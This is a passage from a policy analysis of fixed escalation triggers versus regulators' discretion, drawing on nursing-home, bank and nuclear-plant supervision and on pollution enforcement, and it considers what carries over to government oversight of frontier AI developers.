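Braithwaite and Braithwaite conceded that their main claim "may simply not be true", because all the samples were small and the studies had design flaws. They also suspected that inspectors from different Australian states would disagree more than inspectors trained together. Inspectors can also agree because they have all missed the same thing. American inspectors who watched staff hand out medicines often found errors in 10 percent of cases or more, while Australian visits consistently missed such problems.

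The nursing-home evidence concerns how to write duties and judge whether a home has met them, not how firmly a regulator should fix its response. But it is a reason to be wary of writing hundreds of narrow triggers into an AI escalation schedule, because officials who can choose which trigger to record can also choose the response.

### One bank, two supervisors

Many US banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. The two apply the same rules, and the law requires them to take turns examining each bank at fixed intervals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank. Because the schedule determines who examines the bank next, federal supervisors would not distort the comparison by choosing to visit weaker banks.

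Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors did. In early figures for banks that the states shared with the Federal Reserve, the Fed made 76 percent of the downgrades. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made 65 percent at the banks it shared with the states.

In their 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues reported more bank failures in states with more lenient supervisors. In the 2013 version, they found that a state supervisor's leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe distress at that bank later. These findings suggest that state supervisors were often too lenient, though lenient states may also have had weaker banks for other reasons.

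Agarwal and colleagues changed their explanation between versions of the paper. In 2012 they thought industry capture could explain some of the leniency. A year later they found no support for corruption, including the "revolving door" through which officials move to jobs in the industry. They attributed the gap to differences in staff and money, and in how much supervisors cared about the local economy. An honest official who worries about closing the only bank in town can therefore be consistently lenient, which counts as bias in the delegation model.

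State supervisors did not accept these findings. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on the working paper, and critics objected to the data and to who had analysed it. Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks at the time, so they had ties to one of the supervisors the study found to be tougher. However, the rotation is a strong research design regardless of who uses it, and a leading economics journal later published the findings.

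The study does not show that a fixed schedule would have treated banks more equally. The supervisors differed over the ratings themselves, so if a schedule had tied penalties to ratings, the penalties would have differed too. To avoid this, a regulator would need a trigger that does not depend on an examiner's opinion, or a way to make examiners rate banks consistently.

### Uneven findings beneath the Action Matrix

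The NRC adopted the Action Matrix partly because its regional offices had treated similar plants differently. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) examined the next thirteen years, using about 12,000 findings at 104 reactors. In the table below, "low-level" covers Green findings and the mildest violations, and "serious" covers White, Yellow and Red findings and the three more severe classes of violation.

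| NRC region | Reactors | Low-level findings per reactor | Low-level findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Serious findings per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 26 | 97 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 33 | 57 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Midwest | 24 | 131 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 21 | 154 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

Reactors in the West had 2.7 times as many low-level findings each as reactors in the Southeast. GAO checked several explanations suggested by NRC officials. Inspection hours per reactor were fairly similar and western reactors were younger on average, so neither inspection time nor age explained the gap. Ownership might explain some of it, because 94 percent of southeastern reactors belonged to companies with several plants, which can share expertise, compared with 24 percent in the West. But some NRC staff, including inspectors in the western region, told GAO that the region pursued low-level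 findings more aggressively. Managers also differed over when a problem was serious enough to record, and they could combine several problems into one finding or record them separately.

GAO recommended that the NRC investigate. In a later follow-up, GAO reported that the NRC's own analysis, completed in December 2014, confirmed that regions were applying some of the guidance differently.

A Green finding does not move a plant out of Column 1, but it could still lead to further scrutiny. If a plant had four findings in a year with the same underlying cause, such as workers not following procedures, and the NRC doubted that the company was dealing with it, the NRC's regional office could open a wider issue. Between 2001 and 2012, regional offices did this at 39 percent of plants in the Southeast, 86 percent in the West and 94 percent in the Midwest.

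Serious findings were spread more evenly across regions, except in the Midwest. The Midwest had more because it recorded more than three times as many violations in the lowest of the three serious classes. The NRC handles these violations under its separate enforcement policy, which gives officials more freedom over the response. The findings that determine a plant's column therefore varied less by region.

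NRC officials attributed this consistency to headquarters staff, who attend the meetings on serious findings and check that the grade is accurate, whereas regions settle low-level findings by themselves. If they are right, the consistency came from having several people review each grade. The matrix may have helped indirectly, since people would probably put less effort into the grade if little depended on it.

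GAO's evidence falls short of showing that the oversight process is "totally arbitrary", as Paul Blanch, an engineer and former industry whistleblower, called it in an Associated Press story published by CBS News. NRC officials described two plants with similar faults in their auxiliary feedwater pumps, one rated Green and the other White. The plants had different designs, so the fault created more risk at one than at the other. Treating the plants equally therefore required different ratings, and counting findings by region cannot distinguish cases like this from real inconsistency.

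### Which factories to inspect

All three comparisons so far concern how officials judge what they find. Discretion may be more useful earlier, when they decide where to look. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The regulator had too few inspectors but could close a plant or cut off its electricity and water, and its officials largely decided for themselves which plants to pursue.

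J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on policy, describes the design in its summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The experiment covered 960 high-polluting plants in three districts from 2009 to 2011. The researchers randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections, while the other 479 were inspected as usual. Each of the 481 got one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Officials had no say in how the extra visits were allocated.

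The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance improved only slightly. Duflo and colleagues thought poor targeting was the reason, because the random inspections found few extreme polluters. They modeled how the regulator chose its targets and estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random, even though the officials had poor information about pollution.

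The experiment directly measured the weak effect of extra random visits, but the threefold advantage of discretion depends on the model. That advantage is also over random selection, which nobody proposes as a way to run an agency. A fixed schedule that prioritized the plants with the worst past readings, for example, might do as well as officials or better.

Some evidence for this comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a 2017 conference paper, used machine learning to predict where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. It estimated that OSHA could have averted 66 percent more injuries at the sites it inspected, at no extra cost, by following the predictions. Like the Gujarat figure, this estimate comes from a simulation, and the predictions required records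 from a great many inspections.

Some knowledge is still hard to put into a formula. Until 1990, US nursing-home inspectors had to examine a random sample of residents. Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw them cheat by adding residents who had complained or looked neglected. In a New York scheme, inspectors were supposed to use the patient's chart to judge whether a bedsore was healing. One inspector watched the nursing care instead and found that the patient was getting worse. The scheme's evaluators counted this as a departure from the protocol.

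### Penalties that fit the plant and penalties that rise

Once inspectors find a violation, officials may know what penalty will change the company's behaviour. Karam Kang and Bernardo Silveira studied this in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (2021), using California's enforcement of water-pollution limits. State law sets a minimum penalty of $3,000 for a serious violation, but officials can impose more, so similar violations may lead to different penalties.

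In Kang and Silveira's model, the regulator knows something about what compliance costs each plant and sets penalties accordingly. The plant then decides how much care to take. A stiff penalty is useful against a plant that could easily do better, but achieves little at one that cannot afford to replace its old equipment soon. Their simulations suggested that limiting officials' discretion would make penalties more uniform but lead to more violations. The model's weakness is that it infers what officials wanted and knew from the penalties they set, so a careless official could look like one with unusual priorities.

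A published schedule can make some of these distinctions by raising the penalty each time a company offends. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does something similar with air pollution. Repeat violators face higher fines and may become "high priority violators", a status that most plants find costly. The working paper *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) modelled how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, given the enforcement they expect. It estimated that removing escalation while collecting the same fines would raise the damage from pollution by 164 percent. Without escalation, fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep the damage constant.

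A small example shows where such large numbers can come from. Suppose 100 plants exceed a limit in one year, 90 of them through bad luck and 10 because they put off a $60,000 repair. A flat fine must be over $60,000 to persuade the ten to make the repair, and would then take more than $5.4 million from the 90 unlucky plants. If the first fine is $5,000 and the second is $70,000, the ten will make the repair after their first offence, and all 100 plants will pay a total of only $500,000. The drawback is that each of the ten will exceed the limit once before making the repair.

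This supports a central claim for escalation rules, that companies respond to penalties they have not yet received. But Blundell and colleagues used their model to compare escalation with no escalation, and the EPA leaves its officials some choice over fines. Their results therefore show that expected escalation is valuable, but not whether a regulator must fix every step in advance for companies to expect it.

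### Why the results point in different directions

Duflo and colleagues and Kang and Silveira suggest that discretion is useful, while the banking and nuclear evidence suggests that it is uneven. Much of this conflict arises because the studies compared discretion with different things. The Gujarat study compared officials' judgment with a lottery, the California study compared it with more uniform penalties, and the banking research compared it with the judgment of other officials. None of these studies compared officials with a well-designed schedule that had several grades and took account of a company's record.

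The results are also compatible. Officials may be good at telling which of 960 plants are likely to pollute heavily and still disagree about how severely to grade what they find. They may have good information about a local bank and still treat it too leniently.

The nursing home and bank findings are harder to reconcile. Both groups of officials used judgment under shared criteria, but the Australians agreed closely and the bank supervisors did not. The most likely reason is that each Australian pair worked in the same state under the same scheme, whereas the bank supervisors answered to different governments with different interests in the local economy. The NRC's regions fall in between, since they belong to one agency but settle low-level findings separately. Judgment seems most consistent among people who train together and regularly discuss cases.

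That is discouraging for AI oversight, because officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany may soon be judging the same incident under different laws. Even if each office is consistent in its own decisions, a developer could get three different verdicts. A common schedule of responses would not fix this unless the offices also graded incidents the same way.

### From hundreds of plants to a handful of developers

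The benefit of discretion that Duflo and colleagues measured mostly disappears in frontier AI. Gujarat's officials needed judgment because they could not visit every plant often enough, but a regulator can inspect all five to ten US frontier developers. Inspectors would still have to decide which systems, logs and employees to examine. The way nursing-home inspectors followed up signs of neglect is a reason to leave those choices to AI inspectors, and the response to whatever they find can still be fixed.

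Having few incidents also makes bias harder to detect. GAO could compare regions because it had thousands of findings. Suppose two equally strict teams of AI officials each grade ten incidents, and each team rates 30 percent of incidents as serious in the long run. Their counts of serious incidents will still differ by two or more about 46 percent of the time. A developer could therefore rarely prove that a team was harsh, and the regulator could not rule it out either.

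The Australian method avoids much of this problem. If two teams grade the same incident without conferring, every disagreement is informative, and a regulator could learn a good deal from ten cases. With so few developers, this would take few resources, and the regulator could do it before attaching automatic responses to the grades. If the teams disagreed on four of the ten incidents, the regulator would know that its schedule was not ready.

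It is harder to tell whether the grades are right. An inspector in Gujarat could take a sample from a chimney, and bank supervisors eventually learn which banks fail. An AI official who accepts weak safeguards against a catastrophe may get no feedback for years. She will not know whether she judged well or was lucky, but her confidence may grow anyway. At least for rare and severe events, this undermines the claim that experienced officials have knowledge that can't be written into a schedule, though the people who write the schedule lack that feedback too.

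Escalating penalties for repeat offences transfer best to failures that recur and do limited damage each time, such as late incident reports or security holes left open after a warning. They make little sense for a failure that could be catastrophic the first time, because starting with a small penalty works only if society can tolerate the first offence. The later penalties must also be worse for the developer than fixing the problem. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is too low to achieve this if the fix means delaying a model that earns $300 million a month, so a schedule for large developers would have to escalate through closer inspection and limits on release.

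## Whether fixed triggers prevent delay and capture in bank supervision

US banking law already has an escalation schedule, which runs from limiting a bank's growth to closing it. Congress wrote it in 1991, after supervisors had let insolvent savings institutions stay open for years. The schedule has since been in force during two waves of bank failures, so banking is the closest test of whether fixed triggers stop a regulator from waiting too long.

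### Insolvent but still open

Savings institutions, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly to homebuyers. When interest rates rose around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. Hundreds became insolvent, owing more than their assets were worth. The fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all, so regulators lowered capital requirements, allowed generous accounting and hoped the thrifts would recover.

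This forbearance was dangerous because the owners of an insolvent thrift have little left to lose. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If regulators close it, the insurance fund loses $5 million. If it stays open, its owners can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $15 million. If the bet pays off, the owners end up with $5 million. If it fails, the fund loses $20 million. The fund's expected loss rises to $10 million, twice the cost of closing the thrift at once.

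Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), later put the cost of the thrift crisis at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Delay was only one cause, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that it had roughly doubled the cost.

The best-known case of political pressure involved Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California thrift controlled by Charles Keating. In April 1987, five senators met the regulators who were examining Lincoln. Keating had raised about $1.3 million for the senators' campaigns and causes. Regulators in Washington later took the case from their San Francisco office, which wanted tougher action, and Lincoln stayed open until 1989. Its failure cost the government around $3 billion. The senators may not have caused the delay, since the agency got a new chairman that summer who took a milder view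 of Lincoln.

Supervisors of ordinary banks were slow too. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Regulators could choose from a wide range of measures but preferred to work informally with managers, and about half the banks neither raised their capital levels nor fixed the underlying problem. In testimony that year, GAO said regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest measures, though regulators may have chosen those measures for banks that were easier to save.

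GAO wanted a "tripwire system" that would require forceful action when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices, before its capital ran down. Congress adopted only part of this idea. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) recounts that Congress responded to the failures of the 1980s by adding two sections to the deposit insurance law. Section 38 ties mandatory responses to a bank's capital. Section 39 covers matters such as management, pay and loan quality, but it lets regulators decide whether to demand a corrective plan from a bank they find below standard.

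### Five categories and a deadline

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. Section 38 set up *prompt corrective action*, under which regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and respond more severely as a bank's capital falls. The table gives the ratios that applied during the 2007–2011 crisis. Regulators have since raised some of them and added another measure.

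| Category | Capital in 2011 | Mandatory measures | Optional measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Total at least 10%, Tier 1 at least 6% and leverage at least 5% | None | Move the bank down a category for unsafe practices |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8%, 4% and 4% | FDIC permission to take deposits through brokers | Treat the bank as undercapitalised for unsafe practices |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8%, 4% or 4% | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth; approval for acquisitions and new branches | Any measure from the next category, if necessary |
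| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6%, 3% or 3% | At least one further measure, such as a sale of shares or a merger; approval for executives' bonuses and raises | Choice of further measures, including dismissing directors or executives |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Closure or a government-appointed manager, generally within 90 days | A different course, if the regulator and the FDIC agree and record why |

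The first two ratios compare capital with the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital, the most dependable kind, with average total assets without adjusting for risk. A bank falls into a lower category if it fails any one of the three. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the example of a fast-growing bank that has 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital but is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is 3.5 percent.

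Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $50 million of capital, all of it tangible. Judged only on leverage, it starts in the top category at 5 percent. Losses of $12 million take it to about 3.8 percent, and it must produce a plan and limit its growth. Another $10 million in losses takes it below 3 percent, and the regulator must impose at least one of the stronger measures. After a further $9 million, it has $19 million of capital against $969 million of assets, just under 2 percent, and the 90-day deadline starts. If the accounts are right, the bank can still repay everyone, and the insurance fund loses nothing.

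The schedule also lets regulators be stricter or more lenient than a bank's category requires. If they find unsafe practices, they can treat the bank as one category worse after giving it notice and a chance to be heard. They can postpone closing a critically undercapitalised bank, but must justify the delay again every 90 days. After about nine months they generally have to close it unless it meets several tests and the heads of both the supervising agency and the FDIC certify that it is viable.

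### The triggers in a crisis

Few banks failed in the decade before 2007, so the schedule had its first serious test in the financial crisis. GAO followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed and 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks. Another 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, and only 30 had recovered. A further 25 banks failed without reaching a trigger.

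All 270 failures that followed a trigger cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent at the 25 failed banks that never hit a trigger. After GAO allowed for differences in the banks' condition, the schedule appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Including later failures, more than 300 banks had failed since 2007, costing the fund an estimated total of almost $60 billion.

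This comparison covers only banks that failed, so it cannot show how many others stayed healthy because of the triggers. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often held extra capital to avoid them. Officials also said the 90-day deadline gave potential buyers time to study a failing bank, which raised their bids, and the schedule helped state regulators close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. Defenders of fixed responses predict such benefits, but GAO reported them from interviews and did not measure them.

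The schedule's main weakness was its trigger, reported capital, which usually falls only after problems with loans, earnings or management have appeared. A bank that reported capital of about 2 percent when it closed and cost the fund 27.7 percent of its assets had assets worth roughly 70 cents for every dollar on its books. Part of that gap reflects the expense of selling a failed bank's assets in a slump, but reported capital was plainly far too high. Two fifths of the 270 banks skipped the first stage because their reported capital dropped straight into one of the two lowest categories.

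Regulators often knew a bank was in trouble long before it failed. Among 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards, 82.5 percent had been on a watch or review list in the two years before failure, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. But in a sample of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Among sampled banks that failed later, the share fell to about 22 percent.

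This evidence raises problems for both fixed triggers and discretion. The fixed trigger relied on a late measurement, as advocates of discretion would expect. But the delay came before the mandatory part of the schedule began, when regulators were free to act on better information and many did not. In a joint review published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the regulators' inspectors general judged that regulators had applied the schedule appropriately and that its reliance on capital limited its effect.

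GAO tested whether other measurements would have given earlier warning. In early 2008, bad loans made up 4.5 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1.3 percent at healthy ones. A statistical model that also used earnings, cash-like assets and unstable funding put the average chance of failure within a year at 20 percent for the 25 banks that never hit a trigger and about 3 percent for healthy banks.

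Such warnings also produce many false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in bad loans increased a typical bank's chance of failing within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent. At 7.8 percent, about twelve banks survive the year for every one that fails. That is far too many false alarms to justify closing banks automatically, but an automatic inspection might be well worth its cost.

Bankers used GAO's report to support their complaint that regulators cared too much about capital, according to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*. GAO itself recommended that regulators consider more triggers to force early action against unsafe practices. Of the 29 specialists it surveyed, 23 wanted to change the schedule, and none ranked leaving it alone among their top three options.

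### Silicon Valley Bank

The regulators considered extra triggers but did not add them. Twelve years later, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed without reaching any of the existing triggers. It served technology start-ups, and most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover fully. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital, so it remained well capitalised. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and state officials closed the bank the next morning. Signature Bank in New York failed two days later. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) gives the FDIC's early estimates of the cost to the insurance fund as $20 billion for SVB and $2.5 billion for Signature.

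SVB's supervisors knew about the problem before the bank failed. GAO reported in March 2024 that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had identified numerous concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement action, which would have required the banks to fix them. The San Francisco Fed downgraded SVB in June 2022 and began preparing an enforcement action in August, according to GAO findings quoted by the ABA Banking Journal (2023). The Fed had not finished preparing the action when SVB failed seven months later.

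The Fed's review of SVB's failure, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, blamed the bank first, describing "a textbook case of mismanagement" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). It also criticised the Fed. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, and Barr wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency" (quoted in Blockworks, *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*). Fed staff told GAO that their pressure had led SVB to replace its board chair, chief risk officer and treasurer. American Banker reports that GAO still considered the Fed's actions inadequate, given what the Fed knew about SVB's management and its ability to meet withdrawals.

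The evidence for capture is thin. SVB's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board, but such directors have no formal role in supervision, and the two official reviews mainly described slowness and confusion. Some staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. GAO found that the Fed's procedures were often unclear about when to move from a lower-level concern to an enforcement action. The Fed had also never issued enforceable standards on governance and risk management under Section 39, the discretionary section of the 1991 law, which was written for cases like SVB's. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a second GAO report, said this gap might have delayed stronger action against SVB.

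GAO again asked for triggers based on something other than capital, this time recommending that Congress consider requiring them. It also wanted the Fed's escalation procedures to include measurable criteria. FDIC officials said they planned to change their procedures to require examiners to escalate in certain situations rather than just consider it, according to RegReport's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks in '23 may rest* (2024).

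The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises national banks, had already moved in this direction by adding a policy on persistent weaknesses to its enforcement manual. If a bank's problems continued for a long time, the policy set a "presumption in favor of additional and increasingly severe action(s)", as quoted by Sullivan & Cromwell. This trigger depended on the bank's failure to fix its problems, not on its capital.

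### New limits on examiners

Since late 2025, US bank regulators have been limiting what examiners can require. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) published new principles instructing its staff to concentrate on material financial risks. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen the Fed's focus, not narrow it. The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported that Barr, still a Fed governor, sharply criticised the changes.

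*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tightened the limits on Fed staff. Before issuing a "matter requiring attention" (a finding that a bank must correct) on safety grounds, staff must now show actual harm or a "significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances. If the bank finds the problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable repair, staff will normally make only a non-binding observation. They must also close a finding once the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the repair lasts.

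The OCC and the FDIC went further by putting similar limits into a binding regulation, which they issued on 27 August 2026 and which takes effect on 2 November. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) sets out the resulting tiers:

| Examiner's conclusion | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent, and likely to cause material financial harm or has already done so | Possible formal enforcement, including an order to stop |
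| Matter requiring attention | Imprudent, and could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or has already done so; or a violation of banking law | The bank must correct it and report to its board |
| Supervisory observation | A weakness that does not meet either test | No action required |

The new tests are also fixed rules, but they limit when examiners may act, whereas prompt corrective action under Section 38 sets out when regulators must act. A bank that meets the test for "unsafe" faces no automatic penalty, because officials can still choose to do nothing. Applying the test also requires judgement. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC declined to define "likely" as a percentage or set a period within which the harm must occur.

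Supporters of the rule told the agencies that examiners had been overwhelming banks with complaints about paperwork and making policy in private, one bank at a time. Opponents answered that it is often too late to prevent serious harm once it is likely, and that the rule would leave examiners unable to address unlikely but disastrous risks. The agencies cited SVB as a reason to focus on material financial risks. The bank's 31 open findings could mean that supervisors were distracted or that they failed to follow up. The second explanation is better supported, because supervisors had identified the bank's weak liquidity and management but had not issued an order.

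The OCC revised its enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), at the same time. The manual instructs staff to seek corrections "with the least degree of OCC intervention that is reasonably necessary", and its appendices no longer include the 2023 policy on persistent weaknesses. It still allows any legally supportable action at any time, and the capital triggers remain in force.

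Banks gain the most from these changes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the Fed's principles favour the institutions it supervises in both procedure and substance. Crowell & Moring expects most findings under the OCC and FDIC rule to become observations. The public could also gain if examiners spend the time they save on real dangers. But if they miss a failing bank, much of the cost will fall on the deposit insurance fund, which other banks pay for, so careful banks could subsidise careless ones.

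A policy that benefits banks is not proof of capture, especially when officials adopt and defend it publicly. A more specific allegation appears in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership*, in which opposition senators asked Bowman about reports that she had pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained to her. If the reports are true, fixed triggers would not have protected those examiners, because the pressure came before they had settled their findings.

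The history of SVB is in dispute again. The Fed has begun an *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, saying its earlier review was rushed and limited in scope. A July letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the Fed's inspector general whether the new review broke any rules or wasted public money.

### What carries over to AI

Prompt corrective action seems to have made it harder to leave a bank open for years after its reported capital is gone. That supports the central claim for fixed triggers, that they prevent delay, although the law's effect is hard to separate from that of better economic times. The claim that they prevent capture has weaker support. Lincoln Savings reported profits from sham land sales, so a capital trigger might not have caught it in 1987, and senators could still have pressured the officials checking its accounts.

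Advocates of discretion were right that a single measurement can miss the danger. But discretion also failed, because supervisors who saw the danger at SVB and at many of the banks that failed after 2007 did not act in time. The banking record therefore favours earlier triggers with milder requirements, such as an inspection or a written decision, over relying on late triggers or officials' initiative.

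An AI regulator could not copy the capital triggers, because no agreed number shows how close an AI developer is to a catastrophe in the way that capital shows how close a bank is to insolvency. Accountants may argue about what a loan is worth, but they agree that a bank is insolvent when its debts exceed its assets, and every bank reports its position each quarter under common rules. Bank regulators could also test their triggers against 295 failures that occurred in less than five years. When a trigger came too late, an insurance fund could repay depositors and recover the money from other banks, which would be impossible after many of the accidents that people fear from AI.

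A trigger based on unfinished repairs would be easier to apply to frontier AI. A regulator could require a formal order whenever a developer left a serious finding uncorrected for, say, six months, unless an official approved an override. This rule would need a finding, a date and a check on the repair, but no overall measure of safety. A similar rule might have forced supervisors to decide what to do about SVB long before the run. But developers would dispute the findings, as with the Action Matrix's colours, and inspectors who wanted to avoid a confrontation could call a finding an observation instead.

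## Whether escalation rules hold once they begin to bind

A company that dislikes an escalation rule can try to persuade officials to rewrite it rather than break it, so how well a rule resists pressure depends on how hard it is to change. The OCC could drop its 2023 policy on persistent weaknesses by reissuing a manual, but only Congress can repeal the capital triggers it enacted in 1991.

Two sets of escalation rules were tested in 2026. The NRC loosened the Action Matrix, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to do about commitments that had become hard to keep.

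### A plant with three White findings

Until 14 May 2026, the column for a reactor with three open White findings in the same broad area of performance depended only on the findings' colours. It now also depends on who identified the problems.

| Who identified the problems | Until May 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC identified all three | Column 3, procedure 95002 | Column 2, procedure 95001 |
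| The licensee identified one | Column 3, procedure 95002 | Column 2, procedure 95001 |
| The licensee identified all three | Column 3, procedure 95002 | Column 1, a check during routine inspection |

In Column 2, the company avoids the NRC's own investigation of how far the problems extend, and its meeting can be a conference call with a branch chief. If the three findings fall in the same cornerstone, the company must also look for a common cause. But a fourth or fifth White finding would not change the response, because no number of White findings is now enough to move the company to Column 3.

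### The staff's reasons and the dissent

Gavrilas proposed both changes in June 2025. She argued that each White finding shows low risk and should get its own modest response, just as Green findings do. Procedure 95001 already allows more inspection when a plant has several White findings. She also pointed out that no plant had moved to Column 3 through accumulated White findings since 2015.

Her paper also noted that a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 too long, and that the NRC would lose the check on safety culture that comes with procedure 95002. She suggested clearer guidance, a separate safety culture inspection and, if necessary, a deviation. A response that used to be automatic would therefore happen only if a regional office asked for it and the executive director agreed.

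The commissioners all accepted the credit for problems that licensees identify themselves. They split on whether White findings should add up, and the vote sheets in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) imply a three-to-two majority. Crowell voted against the change in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* (the staff paper's number). He thought the absence of cases since 2015 might mean the rule was working.

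Rough arithmetic suggests that the record supports neither side. Her staff counted 84 findings above Green in ten years across about 95 reactors, or about one per reactor every eleven years. If findings occurred at random and each stayed open for a year, some reactor would have three open at once about every thirty years, and less often if all three had to be in the same area. Ten years without a case are therefore unsurprising, whether or not the rule influenced anyone. But a plant that did reach three would probably not be just unlucky, which is a good reason to investigate it more thoroughly.

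There is also little evidence of a saving. If no plant has moved to Column 3 because of accumulated White findings since 2015, the NRC has spent no time since then on the 95002 inspections that such a move would have required.

Gavrilas's paper contains some evidence against treating each finding separately. The NRC tracks whether a plant's findings share a cause, such as human error. An earlier agency review found that plants with enough findings of one kind were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within a year. Gavrilas used this result to defend the tracking programme. Most of those findings were probably Green, but if small problems together help predict decline, larger ones should too.

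Marzano wanted to see the effect of the first change, crediting licensees for the problems they identify, before deciding on the second (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*). With that credit, fewer White findings will count, so a plant that still reaches three may be in real trouble. Nieh (2025) took the opposite view in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*. He wrote that the NRC had never designed the process to predict decline and that he trusted resident inspectors to notice it, which replaces a trigger with their judgment.

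### Fewer hours of inspection

The matrix responds only to problems that come to light, so the NRC can weaken its effect by inspecting less, without changing its rules. In March 2026 the commissioners approved changes to the baseline inspections. Together with reductions from 2025 and changes to security inspections, these cut direct inspection by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical two-reactor site's direct inspection would fall from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

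The staff had better evidence for this change. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reported that accident precursors (events or faults that bring a plant measurably closer to core damage) had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Sudden reactor shutdowns had roughly halved, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. Neither figure depends much on how hard inspectors look. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent, while findings above Green had fallen by about 70 percent, partly because the NRC had changed some of its security thresholds.

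These trends show that plants have improved, but not how much inspection they need to stay that way, which the staff acknowledged they could not calculate. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, added that the 7 percent figure was misleading, because hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling. He also recalled a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been too busy licensing new plants to pay enough attention to the ones already running.

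An internal document seen by CNN before the vote proposed the deepest cuts in inspection hours for security (48 percent), emergency preparedness (56 percent) and radiation safety (38 percent). NRC inspections in those three areas had produced about a third of the findings above Green. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed.

The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed. The existing programme averaged 280 hours a year. Staff proposed an annual inspection of 175 hours, but the commissioners chose to hold it every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributes this decision to Nieh, who had become chairman. He thought other inspections could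 sample engineering work when necessary. Marzano had argued in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) for an annual inspection because these inspections look for hidden weaknesses before equipment fails, so they can be valuable even when every finding is Green. Crowell wanted no further reduction until the NRC had reviewed the new programme.

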